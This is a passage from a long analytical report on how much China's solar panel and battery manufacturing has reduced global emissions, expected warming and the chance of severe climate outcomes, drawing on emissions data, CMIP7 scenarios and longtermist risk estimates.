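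Gerarden's estimates imply that a 25 per cent rise in panel prices cuts sales by 25 to 43 per cent. If the 450 million tonnes fell in the same proportion, roughly 110 to 190 million tonnes a year would depend on Chinese manufacturing. Buyers today probably respond less to module prices, which are now a smaller part of project costs, but without a large Chinese industry panels could cost well over 25 per cent more.

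These uncertainties multiply. Suppose, as an illustration, that two-thirds of the exported equipment is running, that a fifth of its output goes to extra consumption, and that other manufacturers would have supplied half of the equipment. China's contribution from the 2026 exports would then be 450 × 0.67 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 120 million tonnes a year. That is half a per cent of emissions outside China, and each further year's exports could add a similar amount.

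Manufacturers deserve only part of the credit for the emissions their panels avoid. Myllyvirta estimates that other countries capture about three-quarters of the value of projects and products that use Chinese equipment, through work such as development and installation. An Indian solar farm needs Indian land, grid connections and lenders as well as Chinese cells. India also counts the reduction in its own national total, so adding "emissions avoided by China" to "emissions cut by India" would count the same tonnes twice.

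The export figures also leave out some Chinese activity. Factories that Chinese companies announced abroad in 2023 and 2024 would avoid another 90 million tonnes of emissions a year once built, and the power projects they announced would avoid 40 million. Myllyvirta also excludes the emissions produced by Chinese-backed fossil fuel plants abroad. In Pakistan, Chinese solar panels now compete with such plants, and Jendrischik reports that the panels are reducing the value of coal plants that China owns.

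### Why China's emissions stopped rising

The export estimates exclude panels installed in China. If the 383 GW that BloombergNEF counted there in 2025 produced 13 per cent of full output and displaced power with China's average emissions of 580 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would avoid about 250 million tonnes a year, before allowing for curtailment. This rough estimate suggests that the home market matters about as much as exports.

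China's total emissions have been roughly flat or falling since March 2024, apart from a temporary rise in early 2026. The reasons changed from one period to the next. In the third quarter of 2026, emissions were 3.1 per cent lower than a year earlier, the largest quarterly fall since the Covid lockdowns of 2022 (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*). The table also draws on *Cement drives China’s 2025 emissions dip despite fossil fuel uptick* (CemNet) and *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026).

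| Period | Change from a year earlier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −0.3% | Cement emissions fell 7%; fossil fuel emissions rose 0.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +2% | More wind and solar power went to waste |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −1% | Oil use fell 9%; coal power increased |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −3.1% | Coal power fell 3.3%; transport oil fell 9% |
| January to September 2026 | −0.5% | |

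In the third quarter, China's solar, wind and nuclear output grew by 110 TWh, more than twice the growth in total demand. If all of that increase had displaced coal power emitting about 850 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would have avoided around 93 million tonnes of emissions, about 3 per cent of China's total in a typical quarter. On that estimate, emissions would have been about the same as a year earlier without the growth in clean power. Solar panels account for only part of the avoided emissions, since the figure also includes wind and nuclear power, and less curtailment.

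Electric vehicles reached 67 per cent of passenger car sales in September 2026 and half of heavy truck sales. In the first half of the year, they displaced more oil than the United Kingdom used for all purposes.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil supplies and made that effect larger. People drove the electric vehicles they already had more often, and the effect on oil consumption in the second quarter was almost twice what would be expected from the growth in the fleet. Myllyvirta finds that electric vehicles and public transport cannot explain the whole fall in consumption, which leaves changes in behaviour, some of which may reverse when oil becomes cheap again. But a country without millions of electric vehicles could not have cut its oil use as easily, so the oil shock and China's earlier battery investment reinforced each other.

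China is building fewer homes and so needs less cement and steel. This accounted for the whole decline in its emissions in 2025, because emissions from fossil fuels rose slightly. Crediting clean technology such as solar panels and batteries with the decline would therefore overstate its effect, although fossil fuel emissions would have risen faster without it.

Growth in China's production of synthetic fuels and chemicals from coal has offset some of these gains. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimates in *Record solar growth keeps China’s CO2 falling in first half of 2025* (2025) that this growth added 3 per cent to the country's emissions between 2020 and mid-2025. The industry's coal use grew by 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 but by only 8 per cent in the second, and high coal prices slowed growth further in the third. Growth could pick up again if coal becomes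 cheaper.

### More coal plants, working fewer hours

China is still building coal plants at close to record rates. It opened 30 GW in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half since 2016, and retired only 2.7 GW, according to CREA's *China Coal power review H1 2026* (2026). Work began on another 25.4 GW. Developers proposed or revived a record 162 GW in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10-year global high in 2025*.

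A new coal plant emits little if it seldom runs. If the fleet grows by 5 per cent while its total output falls by 3.3 per cent, the average plant runs 8 per cent fewer hours and emissions from coal power still fall. Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal and when it might stop* finds that growth in China's coal capacity has not predicted growth in coal generation. Batteries should weaken the argument for building coal plants to meet peak demand. Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* reports that China's storage capacity grew by 75 GW in 2025, more than peak demand did.

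New coal plants can still raise emissions, because their owners want to use them. Coal generation rose by 3.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, even though Global Energy Monitor's *China wasted enough wind and solar* reports that curtailed wind and solar power exceeded the entire growth in demand. Myllyvirta attributes part of the problem to new coal capacity and a power market that favours coal. New plants give companies and local governments a reason to defend the contracts that keep coal running, although they do not make higher emissions inevitable.

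### Does the coal boom belong in the same account?

A sceptic could argue that it is misleading to praise cheap Chinese solar panels without counting the coal use that came with them. Seaver Wang of the Breakthrough Institute, a US environmental research group, makes a version of this case in *Six Things the Climate Movement Gets Wrong About China*. Wang accepts that China has helped to establish solar power and batteries, but argues that cheap coal energy has also made its steel, aluminium, glass and battery graphite hard to compete with, which discourages cleaner ways of making them and makes it harder for other countries to start their own solar and battery industries. Wang also argues that China's policies are consistent with 2–3°C of warming and that relying on one country for supplies is reckless.

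Estimates of manufacturing emissions already include the coal that powers solar and battery factories, as they should. Making the 2025 exports emitted 170 million tonnes, about 1.5 per cent of China's annual emissions. Even if production for the home market emitted the same amount, the total would be around 3 per cent, so demand from these factories is too small to explain a nationwide coal boom.

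Making the same goods on cleaner grids would have avoided little compared with what the equipment avoids in use. China's electricity emits 580 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 395 in the average export market. If all the manufacturing emissions came from grid electricity, moving the factories would have cut them by about a third, or 54 million tonnes. The exported equipment avoids that much in less than two months. Even a one-year delay in getting cheap panels would probably have harmed the climate more than the dirty electricity did.

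China would have burned most of the coal it uses for other steel, cement and chemicals even without a solar industry. Changemakr's *China’s coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste* traces the current wave of coal plants to approvals that followed the power shortages of 2021, which high coal prices had largely caused. Without solar panels, China would presumably have needed those plants more. Some may serve as backup for solar power, in which case part of their cost and emissions should be attributed to solar, but solar should also be credited with the coal that the panels save.

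Emissions avoided abroad are harder to separate from emissions produced in China when the same institutions financed the industries behind both. Local officials seeking growth gave land and credit to steel mills and coal plants as well as to solar factories. Xinjiang, long a centre of polysilicon production, also has the largest pipeline of new coal plants of any Chinese province, according to Carbon Brief's *China and India account for 87% of new coal power capacity* (2025). Someone judging China's whole model of growth should therefore count all of its emissions, which were about 11.9 billion tonnes in 2023. Even on Myllyvirta's figures, exports from the three years 2024 to 2026 avoid about 1.1 billion tonnes a year, so China remains a very large net source of emissions on that broader test.

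The strong claim is about investment in solar panels and batteries, so it should be judged against a China that industrialised in much the same way without that investment. That China would also have burned most of the coal, so most of the coal doesn't affect the comparison. Wang's point about other countries' industries does affect it, because it concerns who would have made the panels if Chinese firms had not. His point about Beijing's intentions matters less here, since a panel sold for profit displaces as much coal as one sold to protect the climate.

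## How much lower emissions change the odds of severe warming

Carbon dioxide warms the planet roughly in proportion to the total amount that people have emitted, so a simple multiplication turns tonnes into degrees. The multiplier is the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), the warming caused by each additional 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, is 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. (The IPCC states it per tonne of carbon. *Good news on climate change*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the figure as 1.65°C, with a range of 1.0 to 2.3°C, and a tonne of carbon makes 3.667 tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

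Warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects nearly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air. When emissions stop, the temperature stays roughly constant for about a century. The final temperature therefore depends much more on total emissions than on their timing, and avoiding a tonne in 2060 lowers it about as much as avoiding a tonne in 2030.

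Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The central estimate is 3°C, and the 90 per cent range is about 2 to 5°C. Climate sensitivity is less useful for judging the effect of a shipment of solar panels, because it assumes the concentration stays fixed indefinitely. But uncertainty about its value is one of the main reasons nobody can rule out severe warming, even if emissions stay moderate.

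### From tonnes to degrees

China's clean-energy exports in 2026 should avoid about 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their working lives. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, this would prevent about 0.004°C of warming, or between 0.002 and 0.005°C across the IPCC's range. If only about a quarter of the saving depends on Chinese manufacturing, as in the earlier illustration, the warming prevented falls to 0.001°C. Counting the full saving, ten years of exports on the same scale would prevent 0.04°C.

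Adding up shipments misses much of the effect of cheap equipment, because lower prices also affect what people buy later and from other countries. Another approach is to estimate how much warming a delay would add. Suppose global emissions start falling five years later than they otherwise would, then follow the same path. If they stay near 38 billion tonnes a year during the delay, the world emits an extra 190 billion tonnes, which adds about 0.09°C.

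The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives almost the same figure in its October 2026 Emissions Gap Report. According to the executive summary, republished by Desdemona Despair (2026), every five years of emissions at current levels adds around 200 billion tonnes and raises peak warming by about 0.1°C.

That figure is for a delay in cutting all emissions, but solar panels and batteries can replace only some of them. Power stations and road vehicles produce roughly half of today's emissions. Cement kilns, blast furnaces and aircraft mostly need other solutions, and wind and nuclear plants will replace some of the coal and gas. If solar panels and batteries eventually eliminate a third of today's emissions, a five-year delay in their spread adds about 0.03°C of warming. A three-year delay, the length calculated earlier for the loss of half the world's cumulative panel production, adds about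 0.02°C. Both figures assume that without China the world would follow the same path a few years later.

### Why models expected expensive solar power

Integrated assessment models, which produce most long-run emissions scenarios, badly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams. On average, the teams projected that the cost of building solar installations would fall by 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none of the projections reached 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. An installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but about $20 at the actual rate.

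The IEA's cost projections were also too high, even in scenarios with rapid technical progress. Both groups' projections described what would happen under certain assumptions about policy and growth, so they were not plain forecasts. Still, Way and colleagues plotted actual costs against the most optimistic projections of this kind, so weak policy assumptions cannot explain the error.

Part of the problem came from limits that modellers set by hand. Many of the models use Wright's law, under which costs fall as more is built. When a model's calculations include those future savings, it may add solar farms faster than any real economy could build them. To prevent this, modellers capped the speed of construction and set price floors. Actual prices repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and point out that the limits always make clean energy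 look more expensive.

A forecast made in 2010, using only Wright's law and past data, came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models did. Much of the fall in cost therefore continued an existing trend, so China's investment does not account for the whole gap between projected and actual costs. The trend would still have slowed if nobody had built the factories.

### Forecasts from Wright's law

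Way and colleagues turned Wright's law into a forecast with a margin of error. In each year of the forecast, the cost changes like this:

log cₜ − log cₜ₋₁ = −b (log zₜ − log zₜ₋₁) + noise

Here c is the cost, z is cumulative production and b is the exponent in Wright's law. The noise is a random shock that partly carries over into the next year, and its size depends on how erratic the technology's past costs were. Running the equation many times gives a range of possible future costs. Earlier researchers tested the method on 50 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what followed. In about 6,000 of these forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted.

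Way and colleagues compared the cost of three energy systems: a fast transition that ends fossil fuel use by around 2050, a slower one that ends it by around 2070, and a system in which fossil fuels remain dominant. They estimated that the fast transition has about an 80 per cent chance of costing less than staying with fossil fuels, before counting any damage from climate change. The expected saving is $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year, or $5 trillion at 5 per cent. By 2050, electricity grids cost $140 billion more a year in the fast transition, but the savings from cheaper energy are larger.

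Cheap solar power lowers the odds of severe warming by making very high emissions less likely. If solar is cheaper than coal, a government that abandons its climate policy will not necessarily return to coal.

These forecasts warrant caution because Way and colleagues predict the cost of solar power for a given amount of construction, but not how much the world will build. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which tested an earlier version of the method, assumed that cumulative production of solar modules would keep growing by 32 per cent a year. Most experts at the time expected growth to slow because solar power is difficult to store. They were too pessimistic for years, but growth is now slowing. BloombergNEF expects the world to install roughly 556 GW in 2026, which would add only about a fifth to existing capacity. At a learning rate of 20 per cent,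 costs fall by 8.5 per cent a year when cumulative production grows by 32 per cent, but by less than 6 per cent when it grows by a fifth.

Low costs also do not guarantee that solar projects get built. *Policy-Driven Solar Innovation and Deployment Remains Critical for US Grid Decarbonization* (2022) argues that low prices and market forces alone are unlikely to expand solar power fast enough to meet American climate targets. *Good news on climate change* argues more broadly that local opposition, problems with grid connections and the falling value of midday power have held solar back more than its cost has.

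The forecasts' success also doesn't show what caused costs to fall. Way and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much the world builds, and reached similar conclusions. In past tests, this method was about as accurate as their original one, so the wartime and battery studies are better evidence of how much production itself lowers costs.

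### The worst case that became business as usual

For about a decade, much research on the effects of climate change relied on a scenario called RCP8.5. The name refers to the extra 8.5 watts that greenhouse gases and other human influences would add to each square metre of the Earth by 2100. In the scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple over the century, coal use grows about fivefold, and factories turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short.

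RCP8.5's developers chose it to represent the high end of the scenarios then available, at around the 90th percentile. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that modellers had not designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so the percentile did not mean that the world had a 10 per cent chance of reaching RCP8.5. But many people came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios communicated poorly with the climate scientists who used them.

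The high-emissions scenario seemed more plausible when it appeared in 2011 than it does now, partly because of China's coal boom. Global emissions had risen by 30 per cent in a decade, with Chinese coal responsible for a large part of the rise. Clean energy was expensive, and hardly anyone drove an electric car. Cheap Chinese solar panels have since helped to make the scenario implausible.

Critics doubted that the world had enough minable coal for the scenario. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, involves burning another 2.2 trillion tonnes of carbon by 2100, but one estimate puts the carbon in all recoverable fossil fuels at less than 1.6 trillion tonnes. SSP5-8.5 also requires average income to reach about $140,000 a person. *Good news on climate change* argues that a world that rich is unlikely to make so little progress on clean energy.

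Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that a newspaper article had already used a similar argument by Hausfather to play down the need for rapid emissions cuts. Gavin Schmidt, writing on RealClimate (2020), was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but doubted that this would change much.

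Those objections were more about the argument's political use and importance than about whether coal use would grow fivefold. There is also a scientific case for studying extreme scenarios, since they show how ice sheets or forests might respond to high temperatures, but that does not make them likely.

### The new scenarios

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios that climate models will use for the next IPCC assessment. They describe the emissions in SSP5-8.5 as having become implausible because of falling renewable costs, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimated the warming in each scenario with a simple climate model, run 841 times with different settings that fit past warming and the IPCC's estimate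 of climate sensitivity:

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old worst case | about 7,600 | 4.7°C | about 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Medium-low | 1,757 | 2.3°C | 1.7–3.3°C |
| Low | 673 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Very low | 310 | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

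We can also check the TCRE against the table. The high scenario has about 1,000 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than the medium one and 0.4°C more warming.

The medium scenario keeps climate policies as they were in 2025. In the high scenario, governments abandon existing policies, and renewable energy may stop getting cheaper, possibly because countries cannot easily trade the materials for solar panels and batteries. Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They expect the extreme scenarios to be less likely than the middle ones, but do not present the medium scenario as the most likely.

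President Trump said in May 2026 that the UN had admitted its projections were wrong. In reply, Hausfather, Peters and Forster argue in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario was never likely and that the world has made real progress. They add that abandoning it does not make climate change harmless, because the IPCC now expects more damage from each degree of warming than it did.

UNEP's latest projections are close to the medium scenario. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges. UNEP's projection under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the drop, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*. The projection did not fall further in 2026.

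UNEP also concludes that warming will unavoidably exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. In the most ambitious scenario it considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and returns to about 1.5°C by 2100. Cheap panels have made the worst outcomes less likely, but this scenario would still require much deeper cuts than countries have pledged. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, whereas current pledges would cut them by 11–15 per cent.

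### What caused the improvement

SSP5-8.5 leads to roughly 1.7°C more warming than current policies do. Most of this gap is not progress. Hausfather and colleagues compared current policies with the average of many published scenarios that assume no new climate policy, which reaches about 3.5°C. On that comparison, progress accounts for about 0.7°C:

| Reason for the change | Effect on expected warming in 2100 |
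|---|---|
| The old worst case was never the likely course | about 1.0°C |
| Cheaper clean technology, climate policy and slower coal growth | about 0.7°C together |
| Narrower estimates of climate sensitivity | little change in the middle, but a thinner upper tail |

The 0.7°C is uncertain because nobody can observe the world without that progress. It may be too low, since modellers wrote many of the comparison scenarios after clean energy had become cheaper. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows government policies, lowered its warming projection by more, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. But an average of published scenarios depends on which ones researchers chose to write, and the world might have been heading for less warming anyway.

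Hausfather and colleagues do not divide the 0.7°C among its causes, and any division would be partly arbitrary. German and Japanese subsidies were climate and energy policies that made solar panels cheaper, and cheaper panels then made ambitious policies easier to adopt. Policy and cheaper panels both helped slow coal growth, but so did the abundant gas from fracking and the tendency of countries to move away from coal as they get richer.

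In the high scenario, where governments abandon their policies and clean technology improves more slowly, warming in 2100 is 0.4°C higher than in the medium scenario. This suggests that more than half of the 0.7°C of progress could be lost. Part of it should survive a change of government, because cheap panels would still be available.

### Why the chance of 4°C falls faster than the median

A small cut in expected warming can produce a much larger percentage cut in the chance of severe warming. A simple model shows why. Treat warming in 2100 as the product of two uncertain numbers:

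T = E × S

E is the total carbon dioxide that people will have emitted by 2100, and S is the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, including the effect of methane and other gases. In the medium scenario, E is about 5,300 billion tonnes, including roughly 2,500 billion emitted by 2023. For this to produce 2.9°C of warming, S must be about 0.55°C.

Suppose first that E is known exactly, and that the natural logarithm of S follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.17. This gives a 90 per cent range for warming of 2.2 to 3.8°C, very close to Hausfather's. The chance of exceeding 4°C follows in three steps:

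1. Divide 4 by the median of 2.9, which gives 1.38.
2. Take the natural logarithm, 0.32, and divide it by 0.17. The threshold is 1.9 standard deviations above the middle.
3. Look up how much of a bell curve lies beyond that point, which is about 3 per cent.

If the median were 3.0°C, the 4°C threshold would be only 1.7 standard deviations away, and the chance of reaching it would be 4.5 per cent. Lowering the median from 3.0 to 2.9°C, a change of 3 per cent, cuts that chance by about a third. Hausfather's estimates show the same pattern. The provisional version of the medium scenario, published in April 2026, had a median of 2.8°C and about a 2 per cent chance of reaching 4°C. The final version had a median of 2.9°C and about a 3 per cent chance.

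Future emissions are uncertain too. As an assumption, give the logarithm of E a standard deviation of 0.15, which implies about a two-in-three chance that the world emits between 2,100 and 3,700 billion tonnes more by 2100. If E and S are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.17² + 0.15²), or 0.23. The results are:

| Median warming in 2100 | Chance of more than 4°C, emissions known | Chance of more than 4°C, emissions uncertain |
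|---|---|---|
| 3.6°C (without the 0.7°C of progress) | 27% | 32% |
| 3.0°C | 4.5% | 10% |
| 2.93°C | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| 2.9°C (current policies) | 2.9% | 7.8% |

Including uncertainty about emissions raises the estimated chance of 4°C of warming but makes it less sensitive to small changes in the median. Lowering the median from 3.0 to 2.9°C then cuts that chance by about a quarter instead of a third.

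In the model, better knowledge of the climate has also reduced the estimated chance of severe warming. Between its last two assessments, the IPCC narrowed its likely range for warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon from 0.8–2.5°C to 1.0–2.3°C. If emissions are treated as known, the chance of exceeding 4°C under current policies is about 3 per cent. It would be about 8 per cent if S were still as uncertain as the older range implies, and about 33 per cent if median warming were also 3.6°C. Lower emissions account for roughly 24 of the 30 percentage points between 33 and 3, whichever change is calculated first.

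The rest of the reduction comes from better evidence about how the climate works, so it doesn't represent warming that China or anyone else prevented. That evidence helps explain why estimates of the chance of extreme warming have fallen so much. In 2015 the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of more than 6°C at 11 per cent, and *Good news on climate change* now puts it well below 1 per cent.

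### Feedbacks and the years after 2100

Feedbacks in the carbon cycle limit how much emissions cuts can lower the odds of severe warming. As the planet warms, soils and thawing permafrost release more carbon, and forests and oceans may absorb less of what people emit. The same emissions then leave more carbon dioxide in the air. If these feedbacks are stronger or less predictable than current models suggest, the range of possible warming is wider, and a cut in emissions reduces the chance of severe warming by a smaller proportion.

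For example, if the model's combined standard deviation were 0.30 instead of 0.23, lowering the median from 3.0 to 2.9°C would reduce the chance of exceeding 4°C from 17 to 14 per cent. This is a reduction of about a sixth, but in percentage points it is slightly larger than the reduction at 0.23, so stronger feedbacks do not make the emissions cut pointless.

Hausfather's calculations already include some uncertainty about the carbon cycle, but the larger climate models may show more. In previous rounds of modelling, every model used the same carbon dioxide concentrations. In the new round, most models will start from emissions and calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect this may widen the range of results.

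The year 2100 is also an arbitrary cutoff, because warming continues for as long as net carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero. In the medium scenario, they are still 34 billion tonnes a year in 2100. Hausfather puts the chance of exceeding 4°C in that scenario at about 25 per cent by 2150, and eventually at around 50 per cent if emissions continue. In the high scenario, the chance of exceeding 4°C is about 60 per cent by 2150, and the chance of reaching 5°C is roughly 20 per cent.

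If cheap solar power only slows emissions, it may postpone severe warming instead of preventing it. It has a more lasting effect if it helps the world reach net zero, which also requires finding clean ways to make steel and cement, and probably removing carbon dioxide from the air.

### China's share of the change

Hausfather and colleagues credit Chinese investment with at least part of the recent fall in solar costs, but they do not estimate how much warming that investment prevented. Way and colleagues base their forecasts on world production, so their results do not isolate China's share. A rough range for China's effect has to come from combining the estimates above.

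The lower end of the range comes from assuming that, without China, solar panels and batteries would have spread five years later. Median warming would then be about 2.93°C instead of 2.9°C. Allowing for uncertainty in emissions, the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2100 would be 8.5 per cent instead of 7.8 per cent.

Starting from the 0.7°C of progress gives a higher estimate. China's share would be 0.08 to 0.12°C if cheap clean technology caused half of that progress, solar panels and batteries accounted for two-thirds of that half, and Chinese investment was responsible for a third to a half of their contribution. These fractions are guesses, though the last is broadly in line with the larger estimates of how much Chinese policy lowered costs. If China's investment avoided about 0.1°C of warming, it would have reduced the chance of exceeding 4°C from about 10 per cent to 8 per cent.

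The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without China's investment. In the first, other countries build the factories a few years late and emissions then follow the same path. That is plausible because there were manufacturers outside China, such as Panasonic, Samsung and Q-Cells, and because evidence suggests that costs fall partly with time. In the second, high prices put emissions on a different path. Spain cut its solar payments when they became too expensive, and other governments might have done the same. Pakistan would probably have imported far fewer panels, and a country that builds coal plants because panels are expensive may still be running them 30 years after panels become cheap.

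## How long-run risk analysts assess the claim

Macrostrategists study which present events and choices most affect humanity's long-run future. Many are longtermists, who believe that influencing the world thousands of years from now is a key moral priority. They focus on the last step in the argument, from warming to long-run risk, and ask whether China's investment made climate change less likely to do permanent damage.

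### Why the tail matters more than the median

Suppose, for illustration, that warming below 4°C has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining humanity's future, and warming above 4°C has a one-in-1,000 chance. If the chance of exceeding 4°C is 8 per cent, warming above 4°C adds 80 in a million to the total chance of ruin, while warming below 4°C adds less than one in a million. Nearly all the risk then comes from warming that will probably never happen, so the probability of exceeding 4°C matters far more than the most likely temperature.

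Insurance regulators reason similarly when they make companies hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) suggests setting emissions policy the same way, by deciding how large a chance of the worst case society will accept.

Climate change would threaten the whole future if it caused human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. It could also do so indirectly, by making war between nuclear powers more likely or by making recovery from such a war harder. A disaster that killed millions would not count as existential if humanity later recovered, so a longtermist can call climate change one of the world's most important problems and still think its existential risk is tiny.

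### Halstead's estimates

In his book-length 2022 report *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead concluded that the most likely warming under current policy had fallen from 4°C to about 2.7°C. He put the chance of 4°C at around 5 per cent, and said the chance of 6°C had dropped from more than 10 per cent to well below 1 per cent. He had made much the same argument a year earlier in *Good news on climate change*, written with Johannes Ackva, who led climate research at the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge.

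Some of the fall in the 6°C figure comes from correcting Wagner and Weitzman's 2015 estimate, which relied on the IPCC's older range for climate sensitivity. Halstead adds that some of Weitzman's earlier work began by treating every value of climate sensitivity as equally likely, which makes extreme values look more probable. One reader of *Good news on climate change* objected that people could have known the 2015 estimate was wrong when it came out. Halstead agreed that many of the corrections had been in the scientific literature for some time.

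The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 in *The Precipice* (2020). In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he argues that the risk has since fallen for two reasons. The first is that people changed what they did and lowered emissions, which reduced the risk itself. The second is that scientists narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, which reduced only the estimate of the risk, because they learned that the climate was less dangerous than they had feared.

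Both *Good news on climate change* and Halstead's longer report list the falling cost of renewables and batteries first among the reasons for lower emissions, but neither says how much of the improvement this explains. The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better* (2026) also credits renewable energy, along with emissions cuts. But Halstead cites evidence that emissions growth slowed, from 2.8 per cent a year in 2000–10 to about 1 per cent in 2010–19, partly because economies grew more slowly than expected. Modellers had overestimated emissions growth largely because they overestimated growth in income per person.

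Halstead may also have been too hopeful about solar. He calculated that solar electricity would become 89 per cent cheaper by 2030 if past trends continued, though he acknowledged that they might not. That would require a fall of more than 20 per cent a year. The cost of building a large solar farm fell by only about 12 per cent in total between 2023 and 2025.

Neither *Good news on climate change* nor Halstead's chapter on emissions credits China with making solar panels cheap. The first mentions China's pledge to reach net zero by 2060 and the amount of coal it burned. The second adds that China builds nuclear plants cheaply, typically in around six years. Using these estimates to credit China's solar and battery investment therefore requires further argument.

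### Why Halstead thinks even 4°C is survivable

Halstead's low estimate of existential risk also depends on his view of what severe warming would do. Economic models that add up damage sector by sector suggest that 4°C of warming would cost about 5 per cent of world output. Models based on past relationships between temperature and output put the cost at around 25 per cent, but he considers them less reliable. Average incomes should still rise by several hundred per cent this century, and farmers should produce more food per person than today. He expects the harm to fall mainly on poor countries in the tropics, some of which may end up worse off than they are now.

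Extinction would require much more extreme warming. Models suggest that runaway warming would require carbon dioxide to pass 3,000 parts per million, about seven times the level when Halstead was writing. He thinks the world's recoverable fossil fuels could not produce that much. The Earth has also been more than 17°C warmer several times without runaway warming killing all life. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get the estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

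His best guess for the indirect risk, chiefly from war between major powers, is also about 1 in 100,000, and he finds it hard to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000. He warns that there is almost no research on many of the numbers in that model. Even so, he concludes that engineered pandemics, advanced AI and nuclear war deserve more attention from people choosing where to put extra effort, because far fewer people work on them.

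Halstead did this research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill treats clean-energy innovation as a benchmark for other longtermist projects because it has several benefits. For example, it leaves coal in the ground that survivors of a collapse could use to rebuild industry. Solar panels therefore have some long-run value even if warming poses almost no existential risk.

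### *Climate Endgame* and the forum critics

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes. It questions whether anyone knows enough to dismiss the possibility of extinction, but does not estimate how likely extinction is.

Part of the analysts' argument concerns feedbacks in the carbon cycle, such as thawing permafrost. Some of these changes may happen abruptly once the temperature passes a threshold, and crossing one threshold could make crossing another more likely. Some simulations suggest that a high enough concentration of carbon dioxide would break up low clouds over the oceans and cause about 8°C of further warming.

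Their other main concern is how societies would respond. A cyclone that destroys a power grid, for instance, leaves people without cooling if a heatwave follows. Several such shocks could spread through food supplies, banks and governments at once, as failures spread between countries in the 2007–08 financial crisis. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. In a scenario with high emissions and high population growth, about 2 billion would by 2070, many of them in politically fragile states.

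Kemp and colleagues also describe "latent risk", damage that people can manage in normal times but not after another catastrophe. A country that can irrigate its fields during a drought may lose that ability after a nuclear war. On this view, climate change could contribute to the destruction of civilisation even if it could not cause it alone.

A reader of *Good news on climate change* raised a related objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader cited the environmental writer Mark Lynas, who put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 per cent with only 2°C of warming. If Lynas is right, more of the danger comes from ordinary warming than from the 5 per cent chance of reaching 4°C, so median warming matters after all. The reader thought Lynas's estimate implausible but said economic models were too crude to rule it out.

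Another reader, commenting on the forum version of *Climate Change & Longtermism*, challenged Halstead's figure of 1 trillion tonnes for the carbon stored in permafrost. The paper Halstead cited gives roughly that amount for the top three metres of soil alone, and 1.7 to 2 trillion tonnes including deeper deposits. Halstead agreed that the IPCC's models left out many specific tipping points.

### How strong is the dissent?

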